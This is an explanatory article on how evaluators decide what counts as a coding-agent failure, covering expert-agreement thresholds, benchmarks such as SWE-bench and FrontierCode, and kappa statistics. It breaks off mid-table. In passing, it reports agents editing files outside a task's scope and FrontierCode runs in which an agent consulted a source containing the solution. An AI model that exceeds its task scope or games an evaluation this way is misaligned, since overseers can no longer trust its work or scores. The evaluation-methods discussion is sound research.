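# Using expert agreement to decide what counts as an AI agent failure

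## What does it mean to let expert agreement define an agent failure?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps with tools, such as editing files and running commands. People who evaluate agents have to decide which of an agent's actions are failures and which are just choices that someone else would have made differently. One way is to ask experienced practitioners and count a behaviour as a failure only if enough of them would call it one. For agents that write software, a simple version of the rule is "most senior engineers would call this an error". Evaluators use such rules to produce ground truth, the labels they treat as correct when they score an agent, a test or a judge.

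### Code review, and why tests do not settle the matter

A codebase is the source code of a program. To change it, an engineer or agent writes a patch (a set of edits) and submits it as a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the patch into the program. Other people examine the proposal before it is merged, a process called code review. According to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*, a reviewer ends a review with a general comment, an approval, or a request for changes that the author should make before merging. A maintainer is a person with authority to accept or reject changes to a codebase, and a blocking issue is a fault that a reviewer would insist on having fixed before the merge.

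Human review is slow, so most benchmarks for coding agents rely on an automated grader that marks the work as passed or failed. The grader is usually a set of tests, each of which runs part of the code and checks the result. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an influential design. Each task starts from a real problem report in an open-source project that was resolved by a human-written change, known as the gold patch. The agent's patch must pass the tests that failed before the gold patch and passed after it, without breaking the tests that passed both before and after. The agent never sees either group of tests.

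Such a grader can fail correct work or pass incorrect work. In one SWE-bench task, the bug report described a software library ignoring a setting called "copy". The test required a warning with exact wording, which the maintainers had chosen in a discussion the agent could not read. It would have failed a sound repair that used a different message. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports a later audit of 138 tasks, 35.5% of which had tests this strict. OpenAI picked those tasks because one of its models could not reliably solve them, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. In a successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, some tests checked so little of the requested feature that they could pass incomplete work, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken in some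 way.

Better tests would fix only some of this, because tests of this type check only local behaviour. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that an agent can pass every test and still degrade the codebase in ways a reviewer would immediately reject. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the test-passing patches they were shown.

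### One patch and five reviewers

An invented example shows the difficulty. An online shop's checkout page crashes whenever a customer types a space in a postcode. An agent receives the report and submits a patch that fixes the crash. The patch adds a new function (a named, reusable piece of code) to remove the spaces, although the codebase already had a helper function that does this. It also rearranges a few lines in an unrelated file that lays out invoice emails. The emails look the same as before, and every test passes.

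An evaluator asks five senior engineers to review the agent's patch. Ana and Ben maintain the shop's codebase, while Chloe, Dev and Ewa work elsewhere.

| Reviewer | Duplicated helper | Edit to the invoice file | Would block the pull request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (maintainer) | An error: every later change to postcodes must now happen twice | Harmless tidying | Yes, over the helper |
| Ben (maintainer) | Acceptable: the function is three lines long | An error: nobody asked for it, and someone must now check the invoices | Yes, over the invoice file |
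| Chloe | An error that can wait for a later clean-up | Harmless tidying | No |
| Dev | Acceptable | An error, too small to hold up a fix | No |
| Ewa | A matter of taste | A matter of taste | No |

All five positions have respectable support. Ana could cite GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them*, which advises reviewers who find an equivalent helper to insist that the two be consolidated before merging, since later agents will copy the duplicate. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) adds that duplicate copies drift apart silently. Chloe's leniency has a parallel in Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for an automated reviewer. One set of sample instructions there ranks refactoring suggestions (proposals to reorganise working code) as minor at most.

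Some evaluators enforce Ben's objection automatically. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark with an automated check for whether a patch changes files it didn't need to, and a maintainer can make that check a condition of passing. As for Ewa, Google expects reviewers not to propose alternatives out of personal opinion, and encourages them to approve a change that improves the codebase without waiting for consensus on a better one.

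### The four choices inside the rule

The standard "most senior engineers would call this an error" sets four things: the question reviewers answer, how serious a fault must be, how many reviewers must object, and who the reviewers are. An evaluator could set any of these differently, and with these five reviewers, changing any one of them can reverse the verdict.

Whether the agent failed depends partly on what the evaluator asks. If the question is whether the patch fixes the reported crash, all five reviewers say yes and the agent has succeeded. If it is whether the patch contains an error, four say yes and the agent has failed. If the evaluator asks about each fault separately, neither gets a majority, because only Ana and Chloe call the duplicated helper an error and only Ben and Dev call the invoice edit one. From the same opinions, a person listing agent mistakes would record none,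 while a person grading whole patches would record a failure.

Treating every rejected pull request as an agent failure, instead of asking experts, is risky. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests from agents and found signs of technical failure in only 126 (35.7%). Another 110 were closed for workflow reasons, such as being superseded by a different change, and the remaining 117 had too little evidence to classify.

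The severity bar is how bad a fault must be before a reviewer counts it as a failure. "Would call it an error" is a lower bar than "would block the pull request." Four of the five reviewers find an error in the patch, but only two would block it, so a majority rule fails the agent under the first wording and passes it under the second. Engineers routinely make this distinction. Google's *How to write code review comments* recommends the label "Nit" for a minor point that the author technically should fix but that will have little effect. Anthropic's automated reviewer separates "Important" bugs, which the author should fix before merging, from nits, which are worth fixing but need not hold up the merge.

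This choice can substantially change how many failures an evaluator counts. In the code-review benchmark that *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) presents, 22.26% of the defects are trivial (misspellings, misaligned text) and another 24.54% are minor. An evaluator who counts every defect would include that 47%, while one who counts only blocking issues would presumably exclude most of it.

The agreement bar is the share of reviewers who must count a fault before it counts in the evaluation. "Most" means at least three out of five. If the severity bar is set at blocking, the patch passes if most reviewers must object, but fails if one objection is enough. With the lower severity bar, the patch fails if most reviewers must object, but passes if all five must, because Ewa sees no error.

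The severity bar determines what each reviewer reports, and the agreement bar determines how the evaluator counts the reports. Together they form an expert-agreement threshold. The two are easy to confuse because raising either one reduces the number of failures counted, so readers can't tell what a "strict" standard means unless the evaluator gives both. Evaluators have to measure how often real reviewers split as these five do, commonly with kappa, a statistic for agreement beyond what chance would produce.

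The result also depends on which experts the evaluator consults. Ana and Ben both block the patch, so the agent fails unanimously if only maintainers are consulted, but none of the three outsiders blocks it. This split is invented, but the pattern is plausible. At Google, a colleague who reviews a change concentrates on whether the code is correct and understandable, while the owner of that part of the codebase is more concerned with whether it will be easy to maintain.

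Describing the experts as "senior" does not narrow the population much either. *AACR-Bench* (2026), another code-review benchmark, relied on more than 80 "senior software engineers" whose stated qualification was more than two years of experience, which many companies would not consider senior.

### How evaluators state the rule in practice

Evaluators have no standard definition of agent failure based on expert agreement, and the phrase "most senior engineers" mostly summarizes a family of practices. The nearest published wording is in skills.sh's *avoiding-false-positives*, a set of instructions for an AI code reviewer. It tells the reviewer to drop any pedantic point that "a senior engineer would not flag" in a real review. This sets a threshold for severity, but the AI has to imagine the engineer's judgment because there is no panel to consult. OpenAI did use panels of engineers in its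 three benchmark checks, but the engineers judged whether test tasks were fair, not whether an agent had erred.

| Source | What the judges assess | Severity bar | Agreement bar | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, building SWE-bench Verified | Whether a task is fair | 2 or more on a scale from 0 to 3 | Any one of three | 93 developers experienced in Python |
| OpenAI, re-auditing SWE-bench Verified | Whether a task is sound | A material issue | Any one of at least six, then a check by a second team | Experienced software engineers |
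| OpenAI, auditing SWE-Bench Pro | Whether a task is broken | A severity rating backed by concrete evidence | Five reviewers, with disagreements escalated | Experienced engineers trained for the audit |
| Lu and colleagues | An agent's patch | A "hard stop" in code review | One maintainer's criteria, which other reviewers then check | Maintainers of the codebase in question |
| skills.sh | A comment by an AI reviewer | Worth flagging in a real review | None | One imagined senior engineer |

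The first row is the clearest published case of a rule that states both bars. The rule is also very sensitive, since a single severe rating removed a task whatever the other two developers thought. Together with a few other grounds for exclusion, it removed 68.3% of the 1,699 tasks examined. OpenAI acknowledged that this probably discarded sound tasks, but accepted the loss to be more confident in the tasks that remained. That tradeoff makes sense for cleaning a benchmark, where losing a task does little harm. Applied to agents' work, the same rule would count a failure whenever any one reviewer strongly disliked the result. The two later audits used adjudication, which settles disagreements through discussion or a further reviewer instead of a vote.

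### The case for the rule, and the basic worry

The most practical argument for an expert-agreement threshold is that it filters out nitpicks. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, who trained an automated code reviewer at OpenAI, express the value of reporting a possible fault as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

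where P is a probability. Suppose the reviewer is certain to be right about a misspelt comment in somebody's private notebook. The last term vanishes, but the cost saved is close to zero and a person still has to read the report, so the total is negative. A true finding can be worth less than silence. Trębacz and colleagues were designing a tool for working engineers, but an evaluation has a similar problem: if it counts every quibble, an agent with forty trivial blemishes looks worse than one that deletes customer records once.

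The rule also ties results to working practice. A team considering an agent wants to know whether its engineers would accept the agent's work, and a panel's verdict is closer to that judgment than a test score is.

Tests also miss some faults. METR's *Research Update* lists several that would keep a patch from being merged, including missing documentation and code that is brittle or hard to read. Lu and colleagues give an example from FrontierCode, in which the task was to send every warning message in a program through one new function. For warnings several lines long, the model Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest the old way. The output is identical, so a test of the output would pass. The benchmark still counts this as a blocking issue, because a later change to the function could separate the first line of a warning from the rest.

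Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, because they can all overlook the same thing. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that agents add significantly more redundant code than humans do, but that reviewers expressed fewer negative emotions about the agents' pull requests. The paper's explanation is that reviewers become less vigilant when code looks plausible and passes its tests. The tone of a comment is only indirect evidence of what the reviewer noticed, but the explanation fits the shop's patch well enough, since an outsider who never searched for the existing helper would have no reason to object to the new one.

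While building a benchmark for code review, the delivery company DoorDash found that its engineers' judgements were valuable but often wrong. The engineers missed real issues and accepted weak claims. The company therefore compared their judgements with two other sources and re-examined the evidence by hand wherever the three sources disagreed. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* also reports that reviewers skim many pull requests instead of reading them closely, although Anthropic sells an automated reviewer and has an interest in saying so.

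How much this worry matters depends on the kind of fault. The people who run the shop's codebase partly decide whether three duplicated lines are tolerable, so if they agree that the lines are not, that mostly settles the question. But suppose the agent's new function also garbled every postcode from one region, and none of the five reviewers tested one. The vote would be zero out of five, but those customers' parcels would still go to the wrong address.

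## What should reviewers be asked to decide?

A reviewer can believe that a patch contains an error, that she would merge it anyway, and that it is 95% of the way to perfect. An evaluator who asked her about only one of these would record a failure, a success or a high mark, depending on the question. Evaluators have used at least five wordings: whether the work contains an error, whether the reviewer would merge it, whether a fault is blocking, how severe the fault is, and how close the work is to mergeable.

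### What each wording captures

Reviewers asked "Is it an error?" have to supply their own definition unless the evaluator gives one. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reproduces a definition that Rahman and colleagues wrote for an AI judge that looks for an agent's first mistake. A step counts as an error only if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at that point, took the task in the wrong direction, and contributed directly to a wrong outcome. The first condition rules out judging the agent in hindsight. Under the last condition, the online shop's patch contains no errors, which Ana would not accept. The crash is gone, so neither the duplicated helper nor the edit to the invoice file contributed to a wrong outcome.

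Reviewers struggle to separate errors from suggestions when definitions are looser. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), three experts sorted 60 code-review comments into bugs, valid suggestions and noise. Each pair of experts gave the same label to between 48% and 75% of the comments.

The answer can also depend on which moment the question refers to. For *CodeReviewBench* (2026), annotators rated 150 comments by automated reviewers and gave only 36 an unqualified yes for accuracy. But the annotators saw the whole pull request, including later edits, so a comment could describe a problem that had since been fixed. After an adjustment for this, 91 comments counted as having identified a real issue at the time of the review.

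Asking reviewers "Would you merge it?" gets an overall judgment, so it captures faults that nobody thought to list. But the answer reflects everything that affects a merge, not only the patch, especially when an evaluator uses real merge decisions instead of asking a panel. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that maintainers accepted 57% of agents' attempts to fix slow code overall, but only 27% in repositories that had merged 40% or fewer of their other pull requests from agents. Some of those repositories may have received worse patches, though local policy probably explains part of the gap.

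Approval is ambiguous too. PagerDuty, a software company, tracks how often its engineers approve an agent's pull request without asking for changes. It warns that this metric does not distinguish excellent requests from those that nobody really scrutinized.

Asking reviewers "Is this fault blocking?" has them judge a single fault instead of the whole patch. The evaluator then learns why a patch failed and can look for the same fault in other patches. But judging each fault separately misses their combined effect. Twenty nits might persuade a maintainer to send a patch back even though none would alone.

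People also disagree about what may block a merge. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system in which agents and the AI reviewers that judge them evolve together. One evolved reviewer had instructions not to fail a patch over style unless the style created a concrete risk to correctness. Another could fail a patch only for a defect visible in the edits. Under that second rule, a duplicated helper could never block a merge, because the original helper is in code that the patch does not touch.

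Severity ratings give more detail than a yes or no, but they need a reference point. *AgentLens* (2026), which compares pairs of agents on the same task, defines severity as the significance of an issue multiplied by how far the two agents differ on it. If both agents delete the customer database, the severity is low because the agents don't differ. This definition is sensible for ranking two agents but useless for deciding whether either is safe to use, so a severity rating from one evaluation may mean nothing in another.

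The last wording, "how close is it to mergeable?", separates near misses from hopeless attempts. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) asked maintainers this as well as whether they would merge each patch. Some of the patches were human-written changes that the same projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted about 68% of these, but rated around 85% of them as at least 80% of the way to mergeable. Much of the disagreement with the projects' past decisions was therefore about the last 20%, where METR thinks subjectivity plays a part.

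Asking for a percentage is also a problem because nobody has defined the unit. A patch that exposes customers' passwords might need only one more line of code, and a reviewer could reasonably call it 98% finished or worthless. METR also asked for the main reason behind each refusal and for the reviewer's confidence. That seems better, since someone who has already read a patch can answer three more questions with little extra effort.

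### METR's first checklist

In August 2025, before that study, METR had tried breaking the merge question into a fixed list of faults. It gave 18 tasks to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model now several generations old. Fifteen tasks came from stdlib-js, a large JavaScript library, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. Each task had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours.

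METR first ran the tests that the human authors had written for their own versions of the changes. Then METR's researchers read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and checked it for five failure modes. They considered a patch mergeable only if it had none of them.

| Failure mode | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
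| Major parts of the work lack adequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or other automated style checks | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as brittle or verbose code | 64% | 50% |

Across all 18 tasks, the agent passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. None of the 15 patches METR read was mergeable as it stood, and each had at least three of the five problems. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to bring a patch up to standard, or 26 minutes if the patch had already passed the tests. The maintainers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to do the tasks from scratch.

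The zero success rate depends on treating all five faults as blocking. If METR had counted only core functionality, three of the 15 patches would have succeeded. One of these was a function for cutting up text without splitting an emoji. It worked as well as the human version, but it was longer and did not use a counting function that the library already had. METR also marked it down for tests, documentation and formatting, and estimated that the repairs would take 15 minutes. Unlike a verdict alone, the time estimate lets readers decide for themselves whether the patch was a failure or a success that needed tidying.

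Another task showed a limit of the checklist. The agent had to write a function that runs an operation on each item in a list, and its version skipped empty slots while the human version did not. The instructions did not cover empty slots, and METR's reviewer said they were unsure which behaviour was right.

METR acknowledged that the reviewers were not maintainers of either project, that the repair times are rough guesses, and that both projects hold contributors to higher standards than a lot of software needs. Four test-passing patches are also too few to estimate a rate precisely.

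### How FrontierCode turns a maintainer's judgment into a score

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released FrontierCode in June 2026. Maintainers of the relevant codebase write separate criteria for each task. More than 20 maintainers took part, and each spent over 40 hours on each task. Lu and colleagues describe the process as follows.

1. A maintainer chooses a piece of work from their own repository and writes a short description of it. The agent also gets the project's general guidelines on testing and style, but has to infer the rest of what the maintainer wants.
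2. The maintainer lists what a mergeable patch must do. The criteria cover whether the patch solves the problem, breaks nothing else, passes the project's automated checks, includes meaningful tests, stays within scope and fits the conventions of the codebase.
3. Each criterion gets a method of checking. Ordinary tests check behaviour. To find out whether the agent's own tests are any good, the grader runs them on the original, broken code, where they ought to fail. For readability and similar qualities, an AI model reads the patch against an instruction that the maintainer has written.
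4. The maintainer marks each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker and gives it a weight.
5. The grader applies the criteria to the agent's patch. If the patch fails any blocker, it scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted total of the criteria it satisfies.

The blocker label affects the score far more than the weights. Suppose Ana writes three criteria for the shop's task: fix the crash (a blocker worth 6 points), reuse the existing helper (2 points) and leave unrelated files alone (a non-blocker worth 2 points). The agent's patch meets only the first. It scores 6 out of 10 if Ana marks the helper criterion as a non-blocker, but zero if she marks it as a blocker.

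The zero rule makes sense because without it, an agent could make up for a broken feature with tidy names and clear comments, which no maintainer would accept. But the rule also gives a patch one small edit away from acceptance the same score as an empty file. A run can also score zero for reasons other than its code. According to *FrontierCode 1.1*, a description of the benchmark by the outside research group Epoch AI, the revised version gives zero to runs in which the agent used the internet unfairly, for example by consulting a source that contained the solution.

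Lu and colleagues concede that designing such criteria is "inherently subjective", and they added several checks. Each task's author tries to get a passing score with bad work, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might. The author then writes a valid solution that differs from the expected one, and if it fails, the criteria are too rigid. Four more solutions, written to earn different scores between 0 and 100%, show whether the scale separates good work from poor. A lead reviewer and a Cognition researcher must then approve the task.

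Cognition reports that, by its own analysis, this produced 81% fewer misclassifications than other leading benchmarks, but elsewhere in the same announcement it gives 81% as the reduction in wrongly passed work alone, compared with SWE-Bench Pro. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set of 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

### The warning that printed correctly

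A FrontierCode task from jsonschema, a program written in C++, shows that working code can score zero if it fails a blocker. The task involved a new function, LOG_WARNING, which adds the prefix "warning:" and always prints to standard error, the channel that programs use for reporting problems. The maintainer wanted a single call to LOG_WARNING with every line of a message attached to it. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for only the first line of a long warning and sent the later lines straight to standard error, so its patch failed a blocker and scored zero.

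The argument for failing it is that a project puts all its warnings behind one function so that it can later change them all in one place. Suppose the maintainers decide to save warnings to a file. If they edit LOG_WARNING, the file will contain only the first line of each message, and the rest will still appear on the screen. Somebody will then have to search the codebase for the lines that bypass the function, which is the work it was meant to prevent.

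On the other side, nothing is wrong with the program now. The task description also said warnings must always go to standard error, so the maintainer had just ruled out the future change that would cause trouble. Only the first line of each message carries the prefix, and a literal-minded reader could conclude the request covered only that line. A human contributor would have got a one-sentence review comment and fixed the problem in minutes. The evolved reviewer that ignored style problems unless they risked correctness would probably have passed the patch.

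Some engineers object to grading for taste at all. In matt_d's *Senior SWE-Bench* thread on the forum Hacker News, about a similar benchmark, one commenter called it "codified cargo culting" and argued that customers pay programmers to build machines that work, not works of art.

That objection doesn't quite fit this case, because the maintainer's complaint is about the effort a later change would take, not the beauty of the code. The patch left part of the requested job undone, so it seems fair to count a fault. The zero is harder to defend, because how much the fault matters depends on who reads the agent's work before it is merged. A team that reviews every patch would lose a few minutes, but one that merges agents' patches unread would accumulate such faults without noticing.

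### Stricter blockers in version 2.0

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, reports 43% more blocking criteria than the previous version, tasks from 55% more repositories, and larger changes to bigger codebases. It puts particular weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness, meaning correctness conditions that are not stated but that an agent could infer from the request and the code. One such criterion requires the agent to fix every instance of a bug. If the shop's account page crashed on the same postcodes as its checkout page, an agent that repaired only the checkout page would fail, even though the bug report didn't mention the account page.

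Scores fell for every model that Cognition lists under both versions.

| Model | Score under 1.1 | Score under 2.0 | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 grew from about 10 points to about 28. Stricter blockers probably contributed, because each additional blocker is another way to score zero and weaker models presumably run into more of them. But the tasks also became larger and more varied, so stricter blockers don't explain the whole increase.

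In 80% of the benchmark's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, up from 60% in the first version. Cognition explains that its audits kept finding subtle problems in the merged code, including one security vulnerability that it reported to the maintainers. Those problems are a good reason to correct the reference solutions, but the corrections mean that "would the maintainer merge this?" no longer quite describes the standard, since some of the code that maintainers merged might not meet it.

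### Which unstated expectations are fair to test?

Real requests leave most things out, so a realistic benchmark has to hold agents to some unwritten expectations. But it also risks penalizing them for failing to guess what was wanted. *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) has the most explicit policy on which unwritten expectations are fair. Snorkel AI, a company that produces data and benchmarks for AI, built the benchmark with researchers at Princeton and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Its 100 tasks come from 12 open-source projects, and the instructions read like messages from a colleague.

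One task asks the agent to let a testing tool run jobs in several steps. The engineer who originally added the feature had the tool look for a folder named "steps". He could equally have called it "phases", so a test that insisted on "steps" would be unfair. Snorkel AI allows a test on only three grounds:

- The instruction asked for the behaviour.
- The codebase has a consistent practice that affects how the software functions, and a senior engineer would expect a contributor to follow it. An agent that invents a new login system for one part of a program, when the rest shares an existing one, fails on this ground.
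- General good practice requires it and no defensible alternative exists. If a request for data could return 20 million items, the agent has to limit the response or split it into pages, whether or not anyone mentioned this.

Snorkel AI regards most other tests as checks on arbitrary choices. The grounds give a reviewer something to argue from besides taste, but they do not settle the hard cases. LOG_WARNING was a new function, so the codebase had no practice for using it. Reviewers could dispute whether the instruction covered the later lines of a message and whether the agent's version is a defensible alternative. In the shop, the duplicated helper works as well as the original, so it probably does not meet the second ground, even though it annoys Ana.

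A separate quality check handles complaints like Ana's. Two AI models compare the patch with an expert's solution and with the habits of the surrounding code, checking, for example, whether the patch is larger than it needs to be and whether it uses the project's usual libraries. If the project rarely documents its functions, the agent does not have to document them either. How far to trust AI judges with such questions is a separate problem, but Snorkel AI deliberately set a low bar. Its *Senior SWE-Bench* page gives the bar as any score above 2 out of 5, and Henry Ehrenberg, the benchmark's lead researcher, describes it as "above a D" on a scale from A to F.

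With a low bar, many disagreements between reviewers don't affect the result. Ben and Ewa might dispute whether the shop's patch deserves a B or a C, but neither would call it a D, so both would pass it. The drawback is that mediocre code passes. Even so, Ehrenberg says that a surprising number of solutions fall below the line, and Snorkel AI publishes one solve rate for correctness alone and a lower one that includes the quality checks.

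The fairness policy also makes tests hard to write in advance, because a test usually has to assume some name or format. For new features, Snorkel AI therefore has an AI agent write the tests after it has seen the submission, following a recipe from a human expert. Before accepting a task, the company runs this procedure three times on the reference solution, which must pass every time, and three times on an unchanged codebase, which must fail every time. This catches unreliable tests but can't show whether a good solution that takes an unexpected form would pass, so Snorkel AI also tries several reference solutions. Ehrenberg still counts valid alternatives that wrongly fail as part of the benchmark's biggest quality-control problem.

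### What criteria written in advance gain and hide

Written criteria make grading much more consistent. Every agent faces the same list, including agents released a year after the maintainer wrote it, and the standards don't slip when a reviewer gets tired. A maintainer who judges each patch afresh may disagree with the project's own earlier decision, as METR's resubmitted human changes suggest. Written criteria are also easier to criticize. People can argue over LOG_WARNING only because Cognition published the criterion, rather than just reporting that a reviewer disliked the patch.

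But the consistency comes from asking the contested question once, usually of one person. If Ana writes the shop's criteria, every agent that duplicates the helper scores zero, whereas Ben's criteria would let agents duplicate it but not touch the invoice file. Either list would produce repeatable scores, but those scores would not show that the shop's two maintainers disagree. FrontierCode's reviewers can challenge a criterion before the benchmark uses it, but they work with its author until they can approve it, so their earlier disagreements do not show up in an agent's score.

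A fixed list also covers only what its author foresaw. A live reviewer who notices that the new function garbles postcodes from one region can reject the patch, but a grader working from Ana's three criteria would give it full marks for fixing the crash.

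## How is agreement measured, and how much do experienced engineers reach?

Evaluators measure inter-rater agreement by asking two or more reviewers to label the same items independently and counting how often the labels match. They do this because they can't tell from one maintainer's criteria whether a second engineer would have applied the same ones.

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which the reviewers give the same label. It can be high purely by chance. Suppose Ana and Ben each approve 90% of patches at random, without reading them. They will both approve the same 81% of patches and both reject the same 1%, so their raw agreement will be 82%.

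Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two reviewers, removes this coincidental part:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the labels would match if each reviewer kept the same overall mix of labels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 if the reviewers always agree, 0 if they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative if they agree less often. Ana and Ben would score about 0 because they read nothing.

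### A kappa worked by hand

*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) reports enough counts to calculate a kappa. Its benchmark, SWE-CC, tests whether coding agents follow the written contribution rules of 12 open-source projects. One rule, from the mathematics library SymPy, limits the first line of the message describing a change to 71 characters. An AI model turned 823 such rules into small checking programs. Two people with professional software engineering experience then independently accepted or rejected 150 of the programs, based on whether each one enforced its rule. They did not judge the quality of any agent's work.

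| | Reviewer B accepts | Reviewer B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A accepts | 127 | 8 | 135 |
| Reviewer A rejects | 1 | 14 | 15 |
| Total | 128 | 22 | 150 |

1. The reviewers agreed on 127 + 14 = 141 programs, so observed agreement is 141 / 150 = 0.940.
2. Reviewer A accepted 90.0% of the programs and Reviewer B accepted 85.3%. By chance, both would accept 0.900 × 0.853 = 0.768 of them.
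3. By chance, both would reject 0.100 × 0.147 = 0.015 of them. Chance agreement is therefore 0.768 + 0.015 = 0.783.
4. Kappa is (0.940 − 0.783) / (1 − 0.783) = 0.157 / 0.217 = 0.72.

The same table shows that at least one reviewer rejected 23 of the programs, but both rejected only 14. The reviewers agreed on 94% of all programs but on only 61% of those that either thought faulty, and the lower figure matters to anyone counting failures.

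### Why 91% agreement can give a kappa of 0.65

Kappa falls when one label dominates, because two reviewers who nearly always give the same label will often match by chance. *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment* (Erata, Zhou and Huan, 2026) provides an example. Its tool checks whether a written description of old business software matches the code. An AI judge labelled 120 test questions as showing a match, a contradiction or a gap in the description, and a human expert then confirmed or corrected each label.

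For an early version of the description, the labels were fairly mixed. The AI judge and the expert agreed on 77.5% of them, and kappa was 0.63. After several revisions the description was mostly right, so both gave the label "match" to more than 80% of the questions. Raw agreement rose to 91%, but chance agreement also rose, to 74%. Kappa was therefore (0.91 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.65, which was only slightly higher than before.

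Dang and colleagues' reviewers show the same effect in their answers to two narrower questions. For 98.0% of programs, they agreed on whether the program correctly distinguished compliance from violation (kappa 0.72). For 96.7%, they agreed on whether it tested its rule exactly or only approximately (kappa 0.93). The first question had more agreement but a lower kappa because nearly every program passed it, while the second divided the programs more evenly.

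Kappa cannot be calculated when both coders give every item the same label, because chance agreement is then 1 and the formula divides by zero. This happened in one category in *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), where two coders gave all 30 items the same label. In a later round they disagreed on two of the 30, and kappa was 0.474 despite 93.3% raw agreement. The study's policy was to rely on raw agreement, with a minimum of 90%, whenever one label covered at least 85% of the items.

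That policy is reasonable if the common label is the one that matters. But the figures imply that three items got the rare label from at least one coder, and only one of them got it from both. An evaluator would want to know about that disagreement if the rare label meant "the agent failed". As agents improve and most of their patches pass, failure will more often be the rare label, so a report needs both raw agreement and kappa, and preferably the full table of counts.

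### Panels of three or more

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger panels by comparing every pair of reviewers. Five reviewers form ten pairs. Four of the five said that the online shop's patch contained an error, so six pairs matched and raw agreement was 60%. The panel voted two to three on whether to block the patch, so only four pairs matched. That 40% is the lowest raw agreement five people can have when they choose between two labels. Fleiss' kappa averages raw agreement over all the items and subtracts chance agreement, which it estimates from how often the whole panel used each label.

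A four-to-one majority counts as only 60% agreement, even though it sounds decisive. Readers used to figures for two reviewers can therefore easily misjudge a panel's result.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of reviewers, even when some answers are missing, which helps if Dev skips a few patches. It can also weight disagreements by size, so that severity ratings of 0 and 3 count as a bigger disagreement than ratings of 0 and 1.

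All these statistics depend on decisions evaluators make before calculating them. In *An Exploratory Study of Bug-Introducing Changes*, Schulte, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues planned to merge labels such as "system test" and "system testing" before computing alpha, so that differences in wording would not count as disagreement. Merging labels that mean different things also raises the result. When Erata and colleagues combined contradictions and gaps into a single "defect" label, kappa for the early description rose from 0.63 to 0.75.

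The level of agreement also depends on when it is measured. *Smells Depend on the Context* (2026) reports 74% agreement and a kappa of 0.61 after the first round of labelling, and 100% agreement after a session to correct and align the labels. Only the first-round figures measure how far people agree independently.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Evaluators often treat a kappa of 0.61 as the minimum for trustworthy labels. The number comes from a 1977 paper by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who called values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate". They acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary. The other common cut-off, 0.667, comes from Klaus Krippendorff, who developed alpha for research on the content of texts. He recommended a minimum of 0.8 and treated 0.667 as the lowest value that could support tentative conclusions.

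*Modeling Communication Perception in Development Teams Using Monte Carlo Methods* (2025) notes that the usual benchmarks for agreement come from medicine and social science and are hard to apply to software assessments. Khaled El Emam proposed a scale for software, which *An Architecture Process Maturity Model of Software Product Line Engineering* (2015) uses. El Emam's scale labels any kappa below 0.44 "poor", including 0.43, which is moderate on Landis and Koch's scale.

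A fixed cut-off also requires more agreement from some pairs of reviewers than from others. Two reviewers who each pass half of the patches reach 0.61 if they agree on about 81% of them. If they each pass 90% of the patches, they have to agree on about 93%. Choosing a minimum in advance still stops evaluators from deciding afterwards that whatever they got was good enough, but missing it by a few hundredths means very little.

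### Opposing votes in real projects

Panels in studies know that nothing will happen to the code they judge, but reviewers' votes in real projects have consequences. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, 2020) examined 49,694 patches that each had more than one reviewer. The patches came from four projects, two in the OpenStack community, which makes cloud software, and two in the Qt community, which makes tools for building user interfaces.

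Reviewers in both communities score a patch from −2 to +2. A score of +2 approves the patch and −2 blocks it, and only core project members can give either score. Scores of +1 and −1 express an opinion but don't approve or block the patch. Hirao and colleagues called the scores divergent if the same revision of a patch received at least one positive and one negative score. If a reviewer had changed a score, Hirao and colleagues used the original. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

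| Project | Patches with several reviewers | Divergent scores | Divergent scores that include a −2 |
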